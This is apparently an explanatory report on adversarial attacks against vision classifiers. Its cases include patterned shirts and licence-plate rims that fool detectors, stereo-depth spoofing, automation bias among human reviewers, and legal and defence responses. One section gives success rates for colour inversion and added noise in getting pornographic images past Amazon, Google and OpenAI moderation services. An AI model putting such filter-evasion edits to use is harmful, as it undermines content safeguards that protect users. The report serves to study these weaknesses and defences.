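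That is the harder problem for someone who doesn't have the camera's model. Swearingen says the 11 detectors include software used in systems associated with Flock, but none of the reports says that the project had the camera's own detector. The Def Con test is therefore best understood as a transfer attack that used open-source detectors as surrogates. The earlier tests of sticker attacks on commercial cars had the same limitation.

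Everyone who has vouched for the result took part in the test, and Swearingen has been raising money for the project by offering patterned clothing. A crowdfunding campaign with a $5,000 goal had brought in more than $40,000 by the time of the Fast Company article. Neither Cluley nor Carscoops includes a response from Flock. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns offline so that camera companies can't train on them. This makes sense for the project, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the patterns.

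### A shirt made for YOLO

The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes after the Berlin police installed object-recognition cameras at Kotbusser Tor, a busy underground station. The police haven't said which software the cameras use, so he installed YOLO on a camera of his own and attacked that instead.

Weckert started from a random pattern and checked the detector's confidence that a person was present. He then changed the colours, flipped or rotated parts of the pattern, and checked again. He also says he used gradient ascent "to get away from the category of a person". Weckert was running the detector himself, so he could have calculated exact gradients, although his description sounds partly like trial and error.

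Jason Koebler of 404 Media tried the shirt in front of this camera. Koebler (2026) writes in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* that the green box labelled "PERSON" disappeared from the screen when he held the shirt up and returned when he lowered it. This is the clearest observation by an outsider in any of these cases. But Koebler held the shirt in front of his body and doesn't mention trying an ordinary shirt in the same way. The camera also belonged to the artist and ran the software he had designed the pattern for.

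Weckert says he can't claim the shirt works on the police cameras. He expects to need a new pattern for every new version of YOLO. Koebler adds that many earlier anti-surveillance designs stopped working as the software improved.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research on adversarial examples had drifted away from what attackers do. The team, which included people from industry, presented three case studies of working systems and reviewed recent papers from leading conferences.

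In slides about the work, Apruzzese (2023) reports that the researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, a deep-learning system that looks for fake web pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The researchers analysed 100 pages that had evaded the detector to find out how they did it.

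A related study by some of the same people, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), examined hundreds of phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. The detector uses a deep network to compare a screenshot with the real pages of well-known brands. Phishers had got past it with crude changes, and most of the fakes were so poorly made that a person would probably have become suspicious. In a test with 126 people, though, some of the better ones deceived most participants, including IT experts.

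This is good evidence that attackers often don't need gradients, but weaker evidence that nobody uses them, because of how the companies collected the pages. The detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe blocks pages that strongly match a brand, treats weak matches as harmless, and sends only the pages in between to a human analyst. A well-calculated attack would push the score far into the harmless range, so the analyst would never see the page. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues had attackers aim for confident errors for much the same reason. The sample of uncertain pages is therefore likely to miss successful gradient-based attacks.

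Other researchers had raised similar doubts about the standard tests. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how these tests apply to deployed vision models. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some were attacks that academics had carried out on production systems without malice, and the paper questions who would want to carry them out maliciously. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), from IBM Research, criticises studies for assuming that attackers can bypass any defence outside the model, although a deployed model is usually a small part of a larger system.

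These are fair objections to treating a laboratory success rate as a measure of the risk to a product, but they are not fair objections to testing defences against an informed attacker.

The argument also depends on the kind of system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to software that looks for intruders in network traffic, arguing that a real attacker has no access to the model's gradients and that these systems don't take queries from outsiders. This is often reasonable for a company's private network monitor, but much less so for a classifier inside a phone app or a roadside camera, which an attacker can take apart.

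An attacker without gradients can still use most of the method. The main attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses the gradient to decide which variants of a malicious file to try. The paper also considers an attacker who generates random variants, keeps the best one and repeats. Swearingen's 31.7 million trials are the same kind of search.

The evidence from 2022 may also be out of date about how much skill an attack requires. Calculating a physical attack used to require someone who understood the research. The licence-plate rim described earlier cost less than $100, and AI models wrote all its code. This makes gradients easier to use, but it doesn't give phishers a reason to use them when crude pages already work.

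### Simple edits against content filters

Social networks and other websites use commercial services to block pornographic or violent pictures. In *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues tested three of these services with edits anyone could make in a photo program, using about 600,000 queries in all. The researchers needed no gradients, surrogate models or knowledge of the services.

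For the main comparison, the researchers sent 1,000 pornographic pictures to each service. Amazon's flagged 962, Google's 985 and OpenAI's 912. The researchers then edited the flagged pictures and counted how many each service now accepted as safe.

| Edit | Amazon Rekognition | Google Cloud SafeSearch | OpenAI omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the colour | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Swap the red, green and blue values | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
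| Invert the colours, as in a photographic negative | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Add black and white specks | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |

For the specks, the researchers used the heaviest setting that kept similarity to the original at 0.6 or more, where 1 means identical. That limit allows visible damage, but an uploader only needs people to see what the picture shows. A viewer can also undo an inversion with one click in most photo programs.

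Inverting the colours worked much better on some kinds of content than others. It got 34.7% of flagged pictures past OpenAI's service in a second collection, which covered sexual content, violence and self-harm. That was about four times the rate for the pornographic set. Self-harm pictures got through most often. The rate for hateful memes, whose meaning often depends on words in the picture, was 21.5%.

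This case has the best measurements of any here, and the targets were services that customers use. But Alecci and colleagues sent the pictures straight to the services instead of posting them on a social network, where other filters or human moderators might have caught them. They also don't report how often users try such edits. Their results support the practical side of the Apruzzese argument, because an uploader who can get nearly a third of pictures past a filter by adding specks has little need to steal its weights.

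### What the lack of reports can tell us

Apruzzese and colleagues found no gradient-based incident in the public database, and none of the newer cases above is a confirmed one. Weckert had full access to a detector, but it was running on his own camera. Swearingen tested a commercial camera, but apparently without access to its model.

The lack of reported attacks could mean that hardly anyone attempts them. A driver who objects to a camera can cover a number plate or tear the camera down, and a phisher can rely on crude web pages. But some attacks may also succeed without being reported. If Swearingen is right about the 75% threshold, a Flock camera that misses a car saves no photograph to examine. Even when a picture survives, the system's owner may mistake the attack for an ordinary error. Armies and companies that discover an attack also have reasons to keep it quiet.

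How much the silence tells us depends on how often an attack would become public. Suppose the chance is 5% for each attack, independently of the others. With $n$ attacks, the probability of hearing about none of them is $0.95^n$:

| Attacks that took place | Chance of no public report at 5% each | Chance of no public report at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |

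If each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, the absence of reports would be strong evidence that there haven't been a hundred attacks, but hardly any evidence that there hasn't been one. If the chance were 0.1%, it would be weak evidence even against a hundred. Nobody knows the real chance, and it probably differs between a city's cameras and a battlefield.

Published successes have the opposite bias, because artists, security researchers and video makers have good reasons to show a pattern that works, and few people release a video of a patterned shirt that failed to fool a classifier.

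## Why does reliance on automated sensor analysis add to the exposure?

A pattern that fools a classifier may do little harm if a person or a different system also checks the image. Organisations that collect far more images than their staff can review tend to lose those checks. They run one model on the output of many sensors and let it decide which images anyone looks at. Over time, staff may stop expecting the model to miss anything. An attacker who fools the model can then mislead the whole organisation.

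### One model behind many sensors

Suppose three detectors monitor the same road and each misses 10% of trucks. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same truck 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they are copies of one model, a truck with a pattern that fools the model may get past all three. The 10% figure doesn't reflect this risk because it was measured on ordinary trucks.

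Even a small shared weakness matters. Let $c$ be the share of trucks that all the detectors miss for the same reason, and $q$ the chance that each detector independently misses any other truck. Then

$$P(\text{all three miss}) = c + (1-c)\,q^3$$

With $c$ at 2%, $q$ has to be about 8.2% for each detector to still miss 10% of trucks overall. All three then miss about 2.05% of trucks, 20 times the rate if their misses were independent. Adding more copies of the detector can't bring that rate below 2%.

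*Errors in visual search* describes how psychologists test for shared errors by showing people the same displays twice. The share of targets missed both times equals the product of the two miss rates if misses are random, and the smaller of the two rates if people always miss the same targets. An owner could compare two detectors in the same way. If each misses 100 of 1,000 test objects, both should miss about 10 of the same objects if their errors are independent, and 100 if they share every error. The test objects would have to include some with adversarial patterns, because an attacker won't choose objects at random. Buying the detectors from different companies may not make their errors independent, since both companies may have started from the same public encoder.

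According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the Ukrainian armed forces' Delta software combines information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and reconnaissance units. Its video-analysis part uses a single recognition system, Avengers, to find targets. Sharing a system lets every unit's footage improve the training data and every unit receive the same fix, but a pattern that reliably fooled Avengers could hide a vehicle from every unit that relies on it. Cameras at different distances and angles would give the defenders some protection, since printed patterns often work only from certain positions.

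### Misses that nobody sees

Now suppose an army collects a million images, 100 of which show a missile launcher. Its software flags 10,000 images for people to examine, including 90 of those with launchers. The other 10 launchers are among the 990,000 images that nobody will look at. If analysts check 1,000 of these at random, their chance of finding at least one launcher is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{990{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 1\%$$

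They would have to check about 66,000 images for an even chance, and about 256,000 for a 95% chance.

That assumes the analysts spot every launcher they look at. In simple laboratory searches for a plainly visible letter T among Ls, people miss 5% to 10% of targets. The Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025), in a discussion of breast screening, that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. About 0.4% of the women screened in North America have breast cancer, and the launchers in this example are about 400 times rarer than that among the unflagged images.

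The analysts see the software's false alarms, which are the 9,910 flagged images with no launcher. If developers retrain the software only on the analysts' corrections, they will teach it to flag fewer images without showing it any launcher it missed. The owner can measure the misses by planting images of known objects, some with adversarial patterns, and counting how many the software fails to flag. This works only for patterns the owner has thought to try.

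Some proposals would make later checks impossible. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, argues that satellites should analyse and filter images in orbit to send less data to the ground. Shelby Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite imagery for the US government. Filtering in orbit would speed up warnings, especially when communications are poor. But if a satellite deletes an image, nobody can examine it later or run a better model on it. Swearingen says Flock's roadside cameras save no photograph when their confidence is low, which creates the same problem.

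### How people respond to the software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Someone hiding an object from a detector hopes for an error of omission, but most of the experiments below concern advice.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft.

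1. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, and practised on five pictures.
2. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some features hidden.
3. In most rounds they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. It was right or wrong at random.
4. They could then change their answer.

People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures measure reliance rather than error, because changing an answer was sometimes right.

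In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
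| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These are shares of all the disagreements. The researchers estimate, using a statistical model, that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public followed the AI when it was wrong. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of their practice answers right, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gap in following the AI remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but the two surveys were three years apart and the groups differed in other ways, so it is hard to say how much military training helped. The experiment couldn't test errors of omission because every chance to change an answer came with a recommendation.

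Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, they had ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI had failed to mark a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases when using the AI (0.44 against 0.47).

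This is what one would expect if people trust the AI when it flags nothing. But the AI round always came second, and by then the readers may simply have become less willing to call any woman back. That would also explain why they correctly cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, 39% in the AI round instead of 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work as a pilot study. The researchers recommend that manufacturers concentrate on reducing misses, because readers can dismiss false alarms.

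In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists found cancers more accurately with AI support, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This shift of attention helps when the AI has marked the right place, but it could also lead radiologists to overlook a cancer the AI has missed, which is what an attacker would try to bring about.

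The strength of the bias depends on the people and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

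None of these experiments tested professional satellite image analysts, who may also lose skill gradually. Trajectory Magazine's *Human-On-The-Loop* warns that people who examine less imagery will become less sensitive to faint signs of activity.

One partial remedy is for people to search an image before they see the software's marks. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, this order led to fewer misses overall with no increase in false alarms, although people missed 11% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, instead of 6%. The method also requires someone to look at every image, which many organisations bought the software to avoid, so it is more practical for a short list of important sites.

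Trusting an automated system too little can be just as dangerous as trusting it too much. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries hit friendly aircraft and killed three people. The automated system had made an error, and the crews' established practice was to follow the system. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it, according to Kahn and colleagues. No one had tried to fool the software in any of these cases.

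### Do more sensors help?

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the results. Suppose two sensors each independently miss 10% of objects and raise a false alarm on 1% of empty images. If the system reports an object when either sensor detects one, it misses only 1% of objects but raises a false alarm on about 2% of empty images. If it requires both sensors to detect the object, false alarms fall to 0.01% of empty images, but it misses 19% of objects.

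| Rule | Objects missed | False alarms per million empty images |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 10,000 |
| Alert if either sensor detects something | 1% | 19,900 |
| Alert only if both do | 19% | 100 |

If an alert requires both sensors to agree, an attacker has to fool only one of them to prevent it. An overloaded organisation will be tempted to use this rule because it nearly eliminates false alarms. Letting either sensor trigger an alert is safer, provided that someone has time to check the false alarms and that one trick doesn't fool both sensors.

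Stereo cameras show how one trick can fool two sensors. A car or robot with two cameras side by side estimates distance from how far an object shifts between the two images:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{f \, B}{d}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the cameras and $d$ is the shift in pixels. Software finds $d$ by matching a patch of the left image to the most similar patch of the right one. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns interfere with this. If stripes repeat every $s$ pixels, a shift of $d + s$ or $d - s$ matches almost as well as $d$. If the cameras are 0.2 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object that shifts by 20 pixels is 10 metres away. If its stripes repeat every 5 pixels, the software could choose a shift of 25 pixels and place the object at 8 metres, or choose 15 pixels and place it at 13.3 metres.

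Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities tested this on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and found the same weakness in all of them. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error by accident.

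This weakness comes from the geometry of the scene, so an attacker may not need any model's weights. The announcement gives no success rates, and simple stripes don't always work. In *DepthVanish*, a plain repeated patch on an object 7 metres away produced an estimate of 7.1 metres, and the researchers had to optimise the pattern to get a larger error. The Florida team developed fixes, including software that recognises repetition and avoids choosing a wrong match. A third ordinary camera at a different spacing might also help, because the false matches would fall at different distances.

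Lidar measures distance with laser pulses rather than by matching two pictures, so paint that confuses a camera may not affect it. But an object's shape affects both sensors, so an attacker can look for a shape that lowers the camera and lidar models' scores at the same time. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), which presents a physical attack on two-camera systems, cites *Invisible for Both Camera and Lidar*, an earlier study of such attacks on combined sensors. Combining the sensors makes the attacker's optimisation problem harder but doesn't rule out fooling both.

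A sensor based on different physics helps most when the attacker's change barely affects what it measures. Paint does little to hide a truck's warm engine from a thermal camera, and a printed pattern hardly changes a radar echo. An attacker can respond with insulating covers, decoys or radar-absorbing material, but these cost more than paint and may be hard to use together. The benefit disappears if the system uses the thermal camera only when the ordinary one detects something.

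### Armies, missile warning and treaties

Armies have strong reasons to automate. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which finds targets in imagery and other data, to match the performance of a targeting unit from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed 20 people, while the older unit had more than 2,000. A smaller staff also leaves far fewer people to notice what the software missed. US Central Command reportedly used the system extensively in the 2026 war against Iran.

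Sensors now produce more imagery in a day than analysts processed in a year during the Cold War. Pierson argues that armies should have software search this imagery first by default, with analysts searching by hand only when they can justify it. Analysts would spend their time on judgement and interpretation.

The earlier example of a million images with 100 launchers supports much of this case. Suppose analysts have time for 10,000 images and spot 90% of the launchers they look at. If they chose the images at random, they would find about one launcher. If the software chose them, they would find 81. If an attacker's pattern hid half of the launchers the software would otherwise flag, the analysts would still find about 40. The real gain from the software is smaller, because analysts know which bases to watch and don't choose at random. An attacker would also presumably hide the most important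 launchers first.

Medical trials also provide some evidence that software can help busy experts. Hall (2026) reports in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* that a randomised trial with 105,915 women found lower rates of cancers appearing between screenings when radiologists used AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' detection rate towards that of specialists. But nobody in these studies was altering the mammograms to fool the software.

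Pierson acknowledges that camouflage and new equipment can make a model obsolete. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and the approval process freezes a model at the version officials tested. An attacker who recovers a frozen model has plenty of time to design a pattern against it. Pierson wants continuous retraining, which would help more against unfamiliar paint than against patterns designed to fool the model.

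Countries put some nuclear missiles on trucks so that an enemy can't find and destroy them all. If a government's software seems to track every truck, its leaders may believe that a first strike would succeed, which would be a disastrous mistake if the software had missed a few launchers. Geist and Lohn (2018) consulted experts for their RAND paper *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* Some feared that relying on AI would lead to new kinds of catastrophic error. Others thought that AI might eventually make fewer mistakes than people and so reduce the danger. Lohn warned that governments might feel pressure to use AI before it was ready, and that an adversary might subvert it.

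Missile warning is better protected than most image analysis because its sensors measure different physical signals. American infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars then track the missile. A printed pattern would not fool either of them. The protection would be weaker if one AI system combined both sources and gave officers only its conclusion.

Treaty verification may soon depend more on satellites. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes an interim agreement that satellites could verify without inspectors on the ground. AI would help detect, classify and count bombers in optical and radar images, and each side would open missile silos when a satellite passed over. Morić and Korda accept that no such system would completely prevent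 cheating, but they expect it to make deception harder.

The country under inspection would control how its bombers looked and know when some of the satellites would pass. Jingjie He's *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025) lists the ways to attack AI analysis of satellite images for arms control: poisoning the training data, evading the model, extracting it, and inferring private data from it. The proposed defences include better monitoring, training for the people involved, and plans for failure. He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, returns to these threats.

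Even so, verification is easier to protect than battlefield surveillance. Inspectors have a limited number of air bases and silos to watch, so people could examine every important image. Morić and Korda would also keep the rule that neither side may interfere with the other's satellite monitoring. A strange pattern on a bomber's wings would then raise suspicion even if it lowered the software's count.

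### Legal duties and defence programmes

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. Backup systems can count towards robustness. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

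Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy and no perturbation budget, so much depends on the technical standards that define "appropriate". Talluri cites an analysis in which Panfili and colleagues found legal difficulties in connecting the article to the terms machine-learning researchers use.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in uses such as biometric identification and law enforcement, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to a drone's target detector or an intelligence agency's satellite software.

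DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid for much of the US work on military systems. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) developed defences against adversarial examples and public tools for testing the defences. A newer programme, SABER, aims to build a team that attacks AI-enabled battlefield systems as an enemy would. Tests on complete systems could include the operators and measure how often they notice that someone has fooled the software.
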